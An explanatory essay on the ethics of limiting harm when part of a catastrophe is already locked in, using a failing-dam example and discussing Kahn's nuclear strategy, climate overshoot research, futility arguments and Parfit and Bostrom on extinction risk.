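# The ethics of limiting harm when part of a catastrophe can no longer be prevented

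## What it means for a catastrophe to be partly locked in

Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens, and harm limitation lowers the severity of one that does. The ethics of harm limitation concerns cases in which prevention has failed or can achieve nothing more, so that some damage is unavoidable but the rest still depends on what people choose. Such cases come up in moral philosophy, nuclear strategy and climate policy, where people disagree over how much it matters to limit the remaining harm and who is obliged to do it. An invented example can introduce a few distinctions needed to follow these disagreements.

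### Committed, avoidable and residual harm

Suppose a dam above a valley is failing. Water has already broken through on one side, and 400 homes will flood whatever anyone does. A crew can still keep another 600 homes further down dry by opening an old diversion channel and sending the water across empty fields. If nobody acts, those homes will flood too.

The 400 homes are committed harm: the part of a harm that no action now available to anyone can prevent. "Locked in" means the same. The 600 homes are avoidable harm, the part that some available action could still prevent or lessen. The two together make up residual harm, which is all the harm still expected once prevention has failed or done what it can:

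residual harm = committed harm + avoidable harm

1,000 homes = 400 homes + 600 homes

The arithmetic is simple, but people make two opposite mistakes. A resident who hears that the dam can't be saved may assume that all 1,000 homes will be lost. An official may report that the crew saved only 60 percent of the homes, even though nobody could have saved the other 400.

Climate researchers sort losses in a similar way. The book *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* has a table, developed from a scheme by Verheyen and Roderick (2008), that divides losses into avoided, unavoided and unavoidable. An unavoided loss is one that people could have prevented but did not, for instance because of financial or political constraints. While the water is still coming, each of the 600 homes is an avoidable loss, and once the flood is over, it is either an avoided loss or an unavoided one.

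Residual harm, as defined above, is measured before the crew starts, but climate scientists use "residual" for what remains after the work is done. *Annex I*, a glossary from the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after efforts both to cut emissions and to adapt. The equivalent figure for the valley would be measured after the crew had finished, and would be between 400 and 1,000 homes.

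Whether the damage is locked in also depends on which harm is meant. The 400 homes can no longer be saved from flooding, but the families inside can still be saved from drowning as long as someone can go door to door to warn them. For simplicity, the figures in the dam example cover only flooded homes.

### Probability and severity

A year earlier, the dam still held. Suppose engineers at that time put the chance of a failure in the coming year at 10 percent, and that a failure with the channel shut would flood all 1,000 homes. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes. The two outcomes here are no flood and a full flood, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 homes.

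Repairing the wall would cut the chance of failure from 10 percent to 4 percent but would not change the size of the flood. Clearing and opening the channel in advance would instead reduce the number of homes flooded to 400, without changing the chance of failure.

| Project | Chance of failure | Homes flooded in a failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 1,000 | 100 homes |
| Repair the wall | 4% | 1,000 | 40 homes |
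| Open the channel | 10% | 400 | 40 homes |
| Both | 4% | 400 | 16 homes |

Repairing the wall is prevention, and opening the channel is harm limitation. Economists who study insurance call effort to reduce the probability of a loss "self-protection" (a burglar alarm, for example) and effort to reduce its size "self-insurance" (a safe). I chose the numbers so that the two projects are equally good when measured by expected harm alone.

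The two options are still very different. Repairing the wall makes a flood less likely, but any flood that does happen will reach the whole valley. Opening the channel leaves floods two and a half times as likely as repairing the wall would, but keeps them from reaching the lower 600 homes. Someone who most wants to avoid any flood will repair the wall, while someone who most fears losing the entire valley will open the channel. Comparing expected harm cannot resolve their disagreement, because they disagree about whether expected harm is the right thing to count.

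The last row of the table shows that each project makes the other less valuable. On its own, the channel reduces the expected harm by 60 homes. If the wall is also repaired, the channel reduces it by only 24, because the flood it guards against is less likely. This follows from the arithmetic, even if nobody behaves badly. It is different from moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risk, or prevent less, because the damage would be smaller or would fall on others. The table doesn't show whether people in a valley with an open channel would start to neglect the wall.

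On the day the wall gives way, the probability of failure is 1 and prevention can no longer lower it. Opening the channel now saves 600 homes, ten times as many as it would have been expected to save a year earlier. Sending a crew that has only a 50% chance of reaching the gate in time still reduces the expected harm from 1,000 homes to 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 700.

The everyday word for all this would be "mitigation", but two professions use it differently. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event, which is harm limitation. In climate policy it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or enlarging the sinks that absorb them, which acts on the cause and is closer to prevention. UNDRR warns of this conflict. "It is too late for mitigation" could therefore mean that the wall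 is past repair or that there is no point in opening the channel. "Harm limitation" has only one meaning. Adaptation is the kind of harm limitation that changes the society exposed to a danger and leaves the danger as it is. Putting the valley's houses on stilts would be adaptation, but diverting the water would not, because it changes the danger itself.

### Locked in for whom, and when

The definition of committed harm contains the words "anyone" and "now", and the number changes with either of them.

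Harm can be locked in for one agent but preventable by another. A household in the lower valley with a pump and a few sandbags might save its own home, but it can't save the other 999. The regional government, which has excavators, can save 600. The household's members would be right to say that they can do nothing for the rest of the valley, but the government would be wrong to say the same. "Committed harm" without a qualifier means harm that nobody could prevent, even if everyone acted together. Harm that the government can prevent is therefore avoidable, even if the household can't prevent it.

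The IPCC similarly defines the limits to adaptation by what a given actor can secure against intolerable risk. At a hard limit, no adaptive action is possible, while at a soft limit, options may exist but are not currently available, so the limit could move.

As time passes, avoidable harm mostly becomes committed harm. A year ago none of the 1,000 homes was committed, because a repair could have saved them all. Today 400 are. If people only wait, the water will have passed the mouth of the channel by tonight and all 1,000 will be committed. In slower catastrophes, some committed harm may become avoidable, since thirty years may bring a means of protection that nobody has today. "Committed" is therefore a weaker word than "inevitable", because it means only that people can't prevent the harm with the means they now have.

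The fact that a loss can no longer be prevented does not excuse anyone who helped cause it. If the dam's owner skipped a repair that would have saved the 400 homes, the owner is still responsible for their loss, even though no one can save them this afternoon.

### Three sources of lock-in

In the dam example, the lock-in comes from physical delay, since the cause has acted but its effect has not yet arrived. Sea level is the largest example of this. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly to warming, so past emissions go on raising the seas for centuries. Carbon Brief's *Rapid emissions cuts would avoid 64cm of locked in sea level rise* covers a study by scientists who use "locked in" and "committed" interchangeably for this rise. Even here, a good part of the harm is avoidable. *Deep emission cuts before mid-century decisive to reduce long-term sea-level rise legacy* (2025), from the UN's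 weather agency, WMO, reports that near-term cuts could spare future generations about 0.6 metres of the rise that emissions between 2020 and 2090 would cause under current policies. This avoidable rise corresponds to the lower 600 homes in the dam example, but it would happen over centuries.

Irreversible acts lock harm in differently from a flood already travelling down a valley. Suppose someone publishes the names of a government's informants. Readers have made copies, and no later act can call them back. A developer that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numerical parameters that let anyone copy, run and alter it, is in a similar position. The informants' names will stay public, but much of the harm that could follow is still avoidable, because the informants can leave the country.

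Matthews and Solomon argue in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* that confusion between committed warming and irreversibility in climate science has hampered understanding of what emission cuts would achieve. Irreversibility also depends on how long the people affected can wait. The IPCC calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. Farmland that takes twenty years to recover from flood mud is permanently lost to a tenant with a five-year lease, but not to the county.

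Many claims of lock-in rest on a prediction that other people will not change course, rather than on physics or a completed act. In a variation of the dam example, the channel can save only 350 of the 600 homes. The other 250 will stay dry only if the owner of a second reservoir upstream holds back its water, which would cost the owner a week's electricity sales. The owner has refused such requests three times before. An engineer who knows this announces that 650 homes are going to flood. That total includes 400 homes that can no longer be saved and 250 that the engineer counts only because the owner is expected to refuse again.

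The forecast may be reliable, and the families in all 650 homes would be wise to pack and treat the owner's stubbornness as being as fixed as the water. The owner cannot reason in the same way. If he says that holding back the water is pointless because the 250 homes will flood anyway, he is citing his own decision as the reason for it. Predictions about conduct differ in kind from physical delay and irreversible acts because the owner can still choose otherwise. Under the definition, the flooding of the 250 homes remains avoidable however confident the engineer is. Announcing the forecast can also change the outcome, since the owner may relent when he hears it, or may conclude that nobody expects any better of him.

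The official vocabulary of climate science mixes physical and social causes of lock-in. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines climate change commitment as unavoidable future change that results from inertia in "the geophysical and socio-economic systems". It lists several versions, including the change that would follow if emissions stayed constant, the change that would follow if the composition of the atmosphere stayed constant, and the warming that would follow if emissions fell to zero. Only the zero-emissions version isolates physical inertia. Calling the constant-emissions figure "unavoidable" assumes that people will go on emitting.

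The difference is very large for temperature. Matthews and Weaver (2010) argued in *Committed climate warming* that temperatures would quickly stabilize or even fall if carbon dioxide emissions stopped, so future warming is "only as inevitable as future emissions". The IPCC's later best estimate, reported in *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023), is that temperature would not change further after carbon dioxide emissions stopped, though the uncertainty is substantial. Newer work by Nathaniel Tarshish and his co-authors, described in the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026), suggests that sustained net-zero emissions could slowly reverse some of the warming. If these estimates are about right, most of the future warming that people describe as locked in is like the 250 homes, because it depends on emissions that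 have not happened yet.

Some avoidable harm is extremely hard to avoid, so it is fair to object to drawing the line so sharply. The upstream owner is one man with one gate, whereas emissions come from power stations, investments, institutions and habits, all of which the IPCC counts as sources of lock-in. When millions of people would have to act together to prevent a harm, none of them can prevent it alone, and calling it "avoidable" can seem absurd. Planners should take that difficulty seriously, but the harm still depends on what people do. Laws, prices and persuasion can change how hard it is to avoid, while they cannot change the speed of water.

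Weisberg, Warner and Naseem (2026) argue in *Unavoidable or Unavoided?* that there is a moral reason to distinguish unavoidable from unavoided losses, because treating them as equivalent "naturalizes preventable harms" and obscures the obligations those harms create. They define an unavoided loss as one that was physically possible to avert, but only by imposing a burden that would have been unacceptable or would have fallen unjustly on the people least responsible. Identifying such a loss therefore requires a judgement about what a community can reasonably bear. If opening the channel would probably kill the crew, for example, it is unclear whether that action counts as "available". It is simplest to say that it does, count the 600 homes as avoidable, and treat the danger as bearing on whether anyone owes the rescue. Otherwise, what looks like an engineer's estimate would include a judgement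 about fair sacrifice.

### The views and the disputes

On one view, every avoidable harm counts, so saving the 600 homes matters as much when 400 others are under water as it would if the 600 were the only homes at risk. On another, avoiding catastrophe altogether matters most by far, above all an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others reply that some failures would be so much worse than others that making failure less terrible deserves its own effort.

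People who agree on all of that can still disagree about what the owner who skipped the repair owes now that he has broken his first duty, and about whether some ways of limiting harm are wrong even when every alternative is worse. It is also unclear how anyone can tell that a harm is locked in, given that such claims have turned out false. Another worry is that people in a valley prepared for a flood will stop looking after their dam. It is uncertain, too, whether people's intuitions about rescuing some and losing others deserve much trust. For AI systems already in use, people dispute which consequences nobody can now reverse, and what can still limit the harm from capabilities that nobody can recall.

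## The view that every avoidable harm counts

If the crew doesn't open the channel, a family in the lower valley will lose its house, its furniture and probably most of its savings. Its loss is the same whether 400 houses further up are already under water or none are. The view that every avoidable harm counts rests on this observation. People who hold this view can grieve over the harm that can no longer be prevented, and be angry with the owner of the dam, but they don't see that harm as a reason to care less about the harm that people can still avert.

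### The argument from additivity

The argument runs as follows:

1. If something bad happens to a person who could have been spared, how bad it is depends on what that person loses.
2. Harm that other people can no longer escape does not make this person's loss any smaller.
3. The badness of a catastrophe is the sum of the badness of everyone's losses.
4. So averting a given loss makes the catastrophe less bad by the same amount, however large the committed harm is.
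5. The strength of the reason to avert a loss depends on how much less bad the outcome becomes, and on what the effort costs.
6. So, at equal cost, people have as much reason to avert a loss inside a catastrophe that is partly locked in as they would have to avert the same loss on its own.

Step 3, usually called additivity, is the key premise. If it is true, the amount of committed harm doesn't affect how much acting improves the outcome. Let C be the committed harm, A the avoidable harm if nobody acts, and B the avoidable harm that remains if somebody does. Acting then improves the outcome by (C + A) − (C + B), which equals A − B for any value of C.

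The argument proves more than the case for limiting harm needs. Opening the channel still matters as long as a larger loss is worse than a smaller one. Additivity is needed only for the stronger claim that opening it matters *just as much* as it would if the upper valley were dry. A person who rejects step 3 can therefore still have a reason to send the crew.

Step 2 is open to doubt. A dry house is worth less to a family if the school and the doctor's surgery were in the part of the valley that flooded. It may be worth more if the grandparents from the upper valley now need somewhere to sleep. Someone who believes in additivity can accept both points and reply that they change how much the family stands to lose, which has to be measured properly before it is added to other losses.

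### What changes if harms do not simply add up

Suppose 10 units of harm are already committed, and some action would cut the avoidable harm from 5 units to 3. Total harm falls from 15 to 13. Without the committed harm, it would fall from 5 to 3. The table shows how much the action improves things if badness equals total harm, grows as its square, or grows as its square root.

| How badness grows | Gain with 10 units committed | Gain with nothing committed |
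|---|---|---|
| In proportion to harm | 15 − 13 = 2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| As the square of harm | 225 − 169 = 56 | 25 − 9 = 16 |
| As the square root of harm | 3.873 − 3.606 ≈ 0.27 | 2.236 − 1.732 ≈ 0.50 |

Each row measures badness on its own scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The committed harm makes the same action three and a half times as valuable in the square row, but roughly half as valuable in the square root row.

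This would matter to a rescue team that could save 2 units in either of two valleys, one of which had already lost 10 units and the other nothing. Under additivity, the team could choose either valley. It would go to the damaged valley under the square and to the intact one under the square root.

When losses make each other worse, each additional loss can do more harm than the one before. A small hospital may be able to treat the first twenty injured people, but the twenty-first has to wait in a corridor. Families with dry houses can take in families whose houses have flooded, but each additional flooded house adds a family that needs beds and leaves fewer families able to offer them. In cases like these, the committed harm is a reason to try harder to prevent the rest.

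The square root is more plausible when people are losing something they share. Once a fire has destroyed most of a medieval quarter, the town has lost most of what made the quarter worth visiting, so the next house to burn is a smaller loss. A river that is already too polluted for fish may not get much worse with another leak.

Both sets of examples count things such as houses and leaks, and the curves describe how those things turn into losses for people. That relationship is a factual matter and will differ from one catastrophe to the next. But suppose the units already measure what people lose, including every knock-on effect. Using the square would then imply that one person's broken leg is worse because strangers have broken theirs, while using the square root would imply that it is less bad. These are moral claims, which are much harder to defend than the factual ones.

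They become harder still as the committed harm grows. With 1,000 units committed instead of 10, the square makes the same cut from 5 to 3 worth 4,016, which is 251 times its value with nothing committed. The square root makes it worth about 0.03, a sixteenth of its value with nothing committed. A paramedic who followed the square root would have far less reason to help a man with a crushed chest after an earthquake than to help a man with the same injury after a car crash. It's hard to see how she could justify this to the first man.

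This does not prove additivity. Someone might think that the end of a whole community is a loss beyond what each of its members suffers. An additive theorist can reply by adding the end of the community to the sum as one more loss. That reply is fair, but it has the drawback of making additivity difficult to refute, because any interaction can be recorded as an extra item. Additivity is left with the claim that nobody's loss counts for less because of what has happened to strangers, which is the part that harm limitation relies on.

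Even in the square root row, the gain never reaches zero. Limiting harm becomes pointless only if the curve goes completely flat, so that beyond some level, more damage makes things no worse. Some people think the curve has an enormous step at human extinction that makes all smaller differences look minor, and they have their own reasons for putting avoiding catastrophe first.

### Kahn's distinguishable postwar states

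In the 1950s, many people believed that the curve went flat for nuclear war. They expected an all-out war to kill everyone, or at least end civilization, so they saw no point in preparing for one. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force, spent much of his career attacking this belief. Kahn (1959) argued in *How Many Can Be Saved* that a thermonuclear war would be an unprecedented catastrophe but would "still be a limited catastrophe", and that its limits might depend sharply on what a country had done beforehand. In the terms used here, he thought the public was mistaking avoidable harm for committed harm.

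Herman Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which lists numbers of dead alongside the time recovery would take. Kahn accepted that every row was a tragedy, but argued that it still mattered a great deal which row a country ended up in, and that planners could influence this. The recovery times reflect a harm that the death counts leave out, because a war that takes generations to recover from also harms people born after it.

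Kahn thought the public was slowly learning to make these distinctions. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of extracts and summaries, reports his view that people in the early 1950s found it hard to distinguish a war with 2 million deaths from one with 100 million, but could do so by the end of the decade. Kahn's remedy for this difficulty was to use numbers openly. He conceded that numbers could give a false appearance of certainty, but he thought people could not communicate even their intuitions accurately without them.

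Kahn (1984) was still making the same argument a quarter of a century later, in *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*. He considered a war that might kill 50 to 100 million people, and wrote that attacks on enemy weapons, together with defences at home, would be worth the effort if they could reduce the toll to between 10 and 40 million. That would save between 10 and 90 million lives. If additivity holds, saving even 10 million people in such a war matters as much as saving 10 million from a war in which nobody else would die.

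Kahn complained that the usual debate considered only two positions, that limiting damage was useless or that it had to be foolproof. He thought some reduction was better than none, and he called it immoral for a nation not to take at least the simple and inexpensive measures. He would even have accepted slightly weaker deterrence in exchange for an enormous reduction in the damage if deterrence failed, a trade one would expect from someone who considers only expected harm.

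Some critics doubted Kahn's figures. In *Agonising Misappraisal*, a review of the book, the physicist Peierls (1961) accepted that Kahn's calculations were probably correct but called their assumptions unrealistic. Kahn's study assumed that production would fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, and that the government would still function well enough to ration food and petrol. It also examined radioactivity, physical destruction and casualties separately. Peierls was staggered that Kahn admitted, on page 92, that if they all happened together "one cannot help but have some doubts".

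In effect, Peierls was accusing Kahn of adding up harms that multiply. If fallout keeps drivers indoors, trucks that survived the blast can't deliver food that survived it. A country like that is closer to the square row of the table than to the first row. If Peierls was right, Kahn's recovery times are far too short for the worst wars. Limiting the damage would still be at least as important, because each city spared would count for more. But when harms multiply, it is harder to know whether a given measure would work, and a planner who can't say whether a shelter programme would save 30 million people or 3 million has little basis for deciding what to spend on it.

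In *I am not going to explain how much of my courtship doctrine*, a mostly sympathetic review, Nicoll (2014) similarly noticed that Kahn lists "unexpected operational gaps" for three historical periods but drops the entry when he turns to future wars.

Peierls also objected to Kahn's conclusion that, with enough planning, the loss of several or even all major American cities, and 5 or perhaps 20 million casualties, might in some circumstances be tolerable. The argument from additivity does not support this conclusion. It can show that 20 million deaths are far less bad than 100 million, but not whether 20 million deaths are tolerable, or for the sake of what.

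Other critics objected to making the comparison at all. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, called the book "a moral tract on mass murder". In July 1965, a reviewer of Kahn's later book *On Escalation* made the charge more carefully in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer wrote that for most people, nuclear war's "unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability", and that people do not want it demystified because they fear that the more ordinary it seems, the more likely it becomes.

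There is some truth in this, because Kahn's comparisons had two uses, and he intended both. A civil defence planner could use them to find out what was worth protecting, but a president could use the same figures to estimate the harm a war would do. If that harm looks bearable, some leader may one day decide to go to war. The abstract of *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists long-term recuperation among the risks that might lead decision-makers to weigh whether to go to war.

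William Lee Miller made a related complaint, that the book was amoral. Kahn (1961) replied in a letter headed *On Thermonuclear War* that a treatise on cancer surgery exists to save lives, and that nobody expects its author to keep repeating this in case readers become indifferent to pain. He added that awe was the worst possible frame of mind for investigating the problem. The analogy is a good answer to the charge that he was callous, but a weaker one to the charge that he made war thinkable, because a book on strategy may affect whether a war starts, and a book on surgery has no such effect on whether anyone gets cancer.

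Even so, that charge does not affect the argument from additivity. It concerns what happens when strategists publish such comparisons, and a person could agree with every row of Kahn's table and still wish he had not published it. Kahn's own answer was that nations are going to run these risks anyway, so they may as well know what the risks are. The 1965 reviewer, who plainly disliked the whole enterprise, thought this answer was "not such a bad one". Whether shelters and similar defences make war more likely is a factual question, and Kahn's assurance that they would not do so to any material degree does not settle it.

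### Every tenth of a degree

Kahn's kind of comparison is now hard to avoid in climate policy. In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit global warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. In October 2025, IPCC chair Jim Skea said that the world was almost certain to exceed that limit. Many researchers have therefore turned to "overshoot", a path on which warming passes 1.5°C and later comes back down. Skea noted that for some time nobody will be able to tell whether the world is on such a path or one where warming stays above the limit.

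Carbon Brief's *Overshoot* (2025) describes the first international conference on overshoot, where the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj called dealing with it "managing failure". Some losses will remain even after temperatures fall. Ralph Regenvanu, Vanuatu's climate minister, listed melted glaciers, extinct species, coral reefs, and cultures erased by the rising sea. A cooler climate in 2095 would also do nothing for a woman killed by a heatwave in 2045.

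How many glaciers disappear and how many people die still depends on how hot it gets and for how long, and some harms depend more on one than the other. Debra Roberts, a former co-chair of one of the IPCC's working groups, asked at the conference whether ten years at 0.2°C above the limit would have the same impacts as twenty years at 0.1°C above it. The two are equal in degrees multiplied by years, but participants pointed out that the peak temperature may be the key factor for heat extremes, while the length of the overshoot matters more for harms that build up over time, such as sea level rise.

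Samuel Lüthi, a researcher at the University of Bern, used mortality data from 850 locations to compare heat-related deaths on two warming paths. One overshoots 1.5°C by 0.1 to 0.3°C and returns to it by 2100, and the other overshoots by less than 0.1°C. The hotter path had 15 percent more heat-related deaths over the century, although it differed by only one or two tenths of a degree and ended at the same temperature.

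Lüthi also found that ten years at 1.6°C would have very similar impacts to five years at 1.7°C. Ten years at 0.1°C above the 1.5°C limit and five years at 0.2°C above it both come to one degree-year, so over this narrow range the deaths roughly fit the additive row of the table. It would be rash to assume the same at three degrees, or for ice sheets.

Other results suggest that lowering temperatures after an overshoot will repair only part of the damage. Marta Mastropietro, of the Politecnico di Milano, presented preliminary estimates of overshoot's effect on the human development index, which combines health, knowledge and standard of living. The losses grew with the peak temperature, and societies later recovered less than half of them, even in the most optimistic scenario. Her estimates leave out irreversible effects such as sea level rise.

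Sea-level rise also depends on how far temperatures fall afterwards. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, who organised the conference, said that stabilising at around 1.5°C might commit the world to two metres of rise, which is a reason to ask whether to go lower. The usual assumption is that temperatures will fall only if people remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. If Tarshish and his co-authors are right about net zero, some of the cooling might happen without net removal, though too slowly to help people already living through an overshoot very much.

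Regenvanu told the conference that "every tenth of a degree matters". If he meant that avoiding each tenth spares someone some harm, the heat deaths support his claim. Activists sometimes seem to mean that every tenth matters equally, which is probably false, because if an ice sheet has a tipping point, the tenth that crosses it will do far more damage than the tenth before.

How people avoid a tenth of a degree of warming also matters. Yi-Ling Hwong, of the research institute IIASA, modelled a world that returns to 1.5°C of warming by reflecting sunlight into space. In her model, some tropical regions have more severe night-time heat than they would in a 2°C world without such intervention, and many regions of the global south become much drier. People in those places would be worse off in these respects even though the global average would improve. Temperature is therefore only a convenient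 proxy for the harms to people that additivity is about.

### When a small reduction seems to change nothing

Some people accept all of this and still think that a small effort is futile, because damage often increases in steps. Suppose that the houses in the lower valley stand on terraces, with 100 houses on each terrace and each terrace 10 centimetres higher than the last. A farmer upstream can lower the flood by one centimetre if he lets water into his own field, which will ruin his crop. Most likely, the same terraces will flood whether or not he does this, so he would save nobody, and these people see no reason for him to give up the crop.

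The standard reply uses expected value. The farmer doesn't know where the flood will stop. If it is equally likely to stop at any of ten levels between one terrace and the next, there is one chance in ten that his centimetre keeps a terrace dry, and in that case it saves 100 houses:

0.1 × 100 = 10 houses

This is exactly what he would achieve if the valley were a smooth slope and every centimetre of water flooded 10 houses. The uneven ground makes the result of his effort less certain but doesn't reduce its average value.

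However, the reply depends on his not knowing how high the water will rise. If a reliable gauge shows that it will peak 5 centimetres above the edge of a terrace, his chance of saving anything is close to zero, and the average is irrelevant to him. If the gauge instead shows that the water will stop just over the edge, his one centimetre saves 100 houses. The average over all possible levels is still 10 houses, so better information helps people decide when to act, but it does not generally excuse doing nothing.

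Slack in the system, which can absorb small contributions, is a more serious problem for the reply. Suppose that the operator of a sluice further down lets water through until the flood reaches a fixed mark. The operator replaces whatever water the farmer takes out, so the farmer's expected effect is zero, however many houses a centimetre of water floods on average. Each system therefore has to be checked to see whether a small contribution has its average effect in expectation.

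Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, describes a case that challenges the reply even where harm doesn't come in lumps. An asteroid will destroy the Earth. People could stop it if everyone went to Kansas and fired a ray gun at it, but most clearly won't go. Each person who does go delays the end by a thousandth of a second. The trip would take a week of the little time you have left. Budolfson concludes that you aren't required to go, and most people will probably agree.

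If benefits simply add up, however, the total favours going. A thousandth of a second of life for each of 8 billion people is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, while you lose 7 days. The trip is therefore certain to give other people about thirteen times what it takes from you.

One response is that additivity is true of how good an outcome is, but morality does not require people to make every sacrifice that would improve the total. This is consistent with the first four steps of the argument. Budolfson goes further. He thinks a person's interests can outweigh those of others when hers are fully at stake and theirs are "only imperceptibly at stake". On that account, the 93 days exist only as a total, because no one person gets to live them. If the trip gave one stranger 93 more days, staying at home would be much harder to justify.

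That seems a reasonable doubt about adding up imperceptible benefits, but it doesn't apply to most harm limitation. A flooded house or a death in a heatwave is a large loss to the people affected. Budolfson does not think that futility excuses ignoring such losses. Under his principle, you need not do something costly if no significant reasons support it, whether those reasons come from people's welfare or from duties and rights. He says there are significant reasons to help "whenever you can make a difference to even one person", even if you can do nothing about the underlying problem.

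He also applies the futility argument only to individuals, not to groups. In another of his examples, a crowd is stampeding and killing people. Each person in it holds a button, and if more than half of them press their buttons, everyone will stop safely. Anyone who stops alone will be trampled, so nobody is required to do that, but everyone is required to press the button. Similarly, he says that if the futility argument is sound, people need not make costly cuts in their own emissions while most others refuse to, but they must still support climate policies that would work. On this view, the farmer could keep his crop as long as the other farmers were keeping theirs, but he would have to vote for a flood board that could make them all open their fields.

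## The view that avoiding catastrophe altogether is what matters

People from outside a valley can rebuild it after even the worst flood, but nobody would be left to rebuild anything after human extinction. Some philosophers conclude that whether humanity keeps or loses its future matters far more than how good or bad things are in either case. They still care whether a flood destroys 400 houses or 1,000, but they think the chance of losing that future should decide where most of the effort goes.

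### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the reference entry *Derek Parfit*'s summary of the passage, everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

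Parfit was counting both the deaths and what the survivors could make possible. If only deaths counted, he would be wrong, because in a world of 8 billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Civilization is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If the 80 million survivors of the first war rebuild, almost all of human history may still be ahead of them, and the second war would destroy that future as well.

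Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many lives this future could hold. In a scenario Bostrom called conservative, a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. On that figure, going from the first war to the second means losing over a million times as many lives as going from peace to the first war.

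Parfit's argument is compatible with simply adding up losses. The total rises enormously at extinction because it then includes people who would never be born. Parfit noted that someone who cares more about science, art and moral progress than about the amount of happiness could agree with him, since extinction would end those too.

Not everyone counts the unborn in this way. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers a third child whom she could have had but never did. If that child lost nothing by never existing, it is hard to see how 10¹⁶ people could. The loss in Parfit's second step would then be 80 million deaths, plus whatever it would mean to the last people alive that nobody would come after them. Roberts also describes the antinatalist view, on which extinction would be better than survival even if the additional people would have been happy and made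 nobody worse off. Few people accept that view, but those who reject it can still doubt that preventing a happy life is a loss on the same scale as ending one.

### Limiting harm just short of extinction

Parfit's comparison can favor harm limitation over prevention. Suppose a war is certain and will kill everyone unless shelters keep 1 percent of people alive. The deaths of the other 7.92 billion are committed harm. Building the shelters is harm limitation, and if Parfit is right, it does more good than preventing a war that would kill 99 percent of people.

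Limiting harm also matters when some people will survive anyway, because a small group of survivors may die out later. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of recovering from a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a 99 percent chance of recovering from one that kills 90 percent. Turning the first war into the second would save 720 million people. It would also add 9 percentage points to the chance of a long future, which on Bostrom's figure is worth 9 × 10¹⁴ lives.

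Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg that makes the same point more generally. It treats the probability that a disaster causes extinction as a product of the probabilities of successive stages. Suppose that a new disease has a 10 percent chance of appearing, a 20 percent chance of spreading worldwide if it appears, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone if it spreads worldwide:

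0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. Only the first concerns whether the disaster happens at all. Quarantine lowers the second and food stores in remote places lower the third, so both are forms of harm limitation.

The two views disagree about disasters that are terrible but have little chance of ending humanity. On the threshold view, the value of limiting deaths in a nuclear war, as Kahn proposed, would depend mostly on whether it made extinction less likely. If it didn't, the tens of millions of lives saved would be tiny next to 10¹⁶. A commenter on *Is existential risk a useless category* rightly objects to calling such differences "negligible" without qualification, because a difference can be negligible compared with the gap between either outcome and utopia and still be very large in absolute terms. Defenders of the threshold view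 therefore need a reason for directing effort elsewhere, such as a limited budget that could do more good by protecting the future.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom turned this line of thought into a rule he called maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule covers more than Parfit's comparison, because a permanent global tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe.

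According to MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Bostrom first argued that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest possible total of well-being and are neutral about risk. He later offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for the good.

His figures make the rule look very hard to dispute. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million, lives. Thorstad replies that this is misleading because existential risk recurs every century. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk would have to be only about two in a million per century. Many longtermists, who think the long-term effects of today's most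 important decisions matter most, put the risk this century at 15 to 20 percent. This seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an extraordinary improvement in safety, most of it in centuries that people alive today can't do much to influence.

This affects Parfit's comparison too. Suppose that the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent in every century. Survivors of the 99 percent war could then expect their descendants to last about four more centuries:

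0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

Even if the survivors recovered completely, Bostrom's figure of a billion lives per century would give 4 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶. Counting the 80 million survivors, the loss in Parfit's second step would be 4.08 billion lives, about half the loss in the first. At 10 billion lives per century, the second loss would again be larger, but only by a factor of about five.

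Defenders of the large figures usually believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", and that the risk will soon fall and stay low. If they are right, the calculation should again include most of the 10¹⁶ lives. The claim that extinction is vastly worse than any other catastrophe therefore depends on a forecast of how safe later centuries will be, as well as on a moral view about people not yet born.

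### When a partial improvement is worth little

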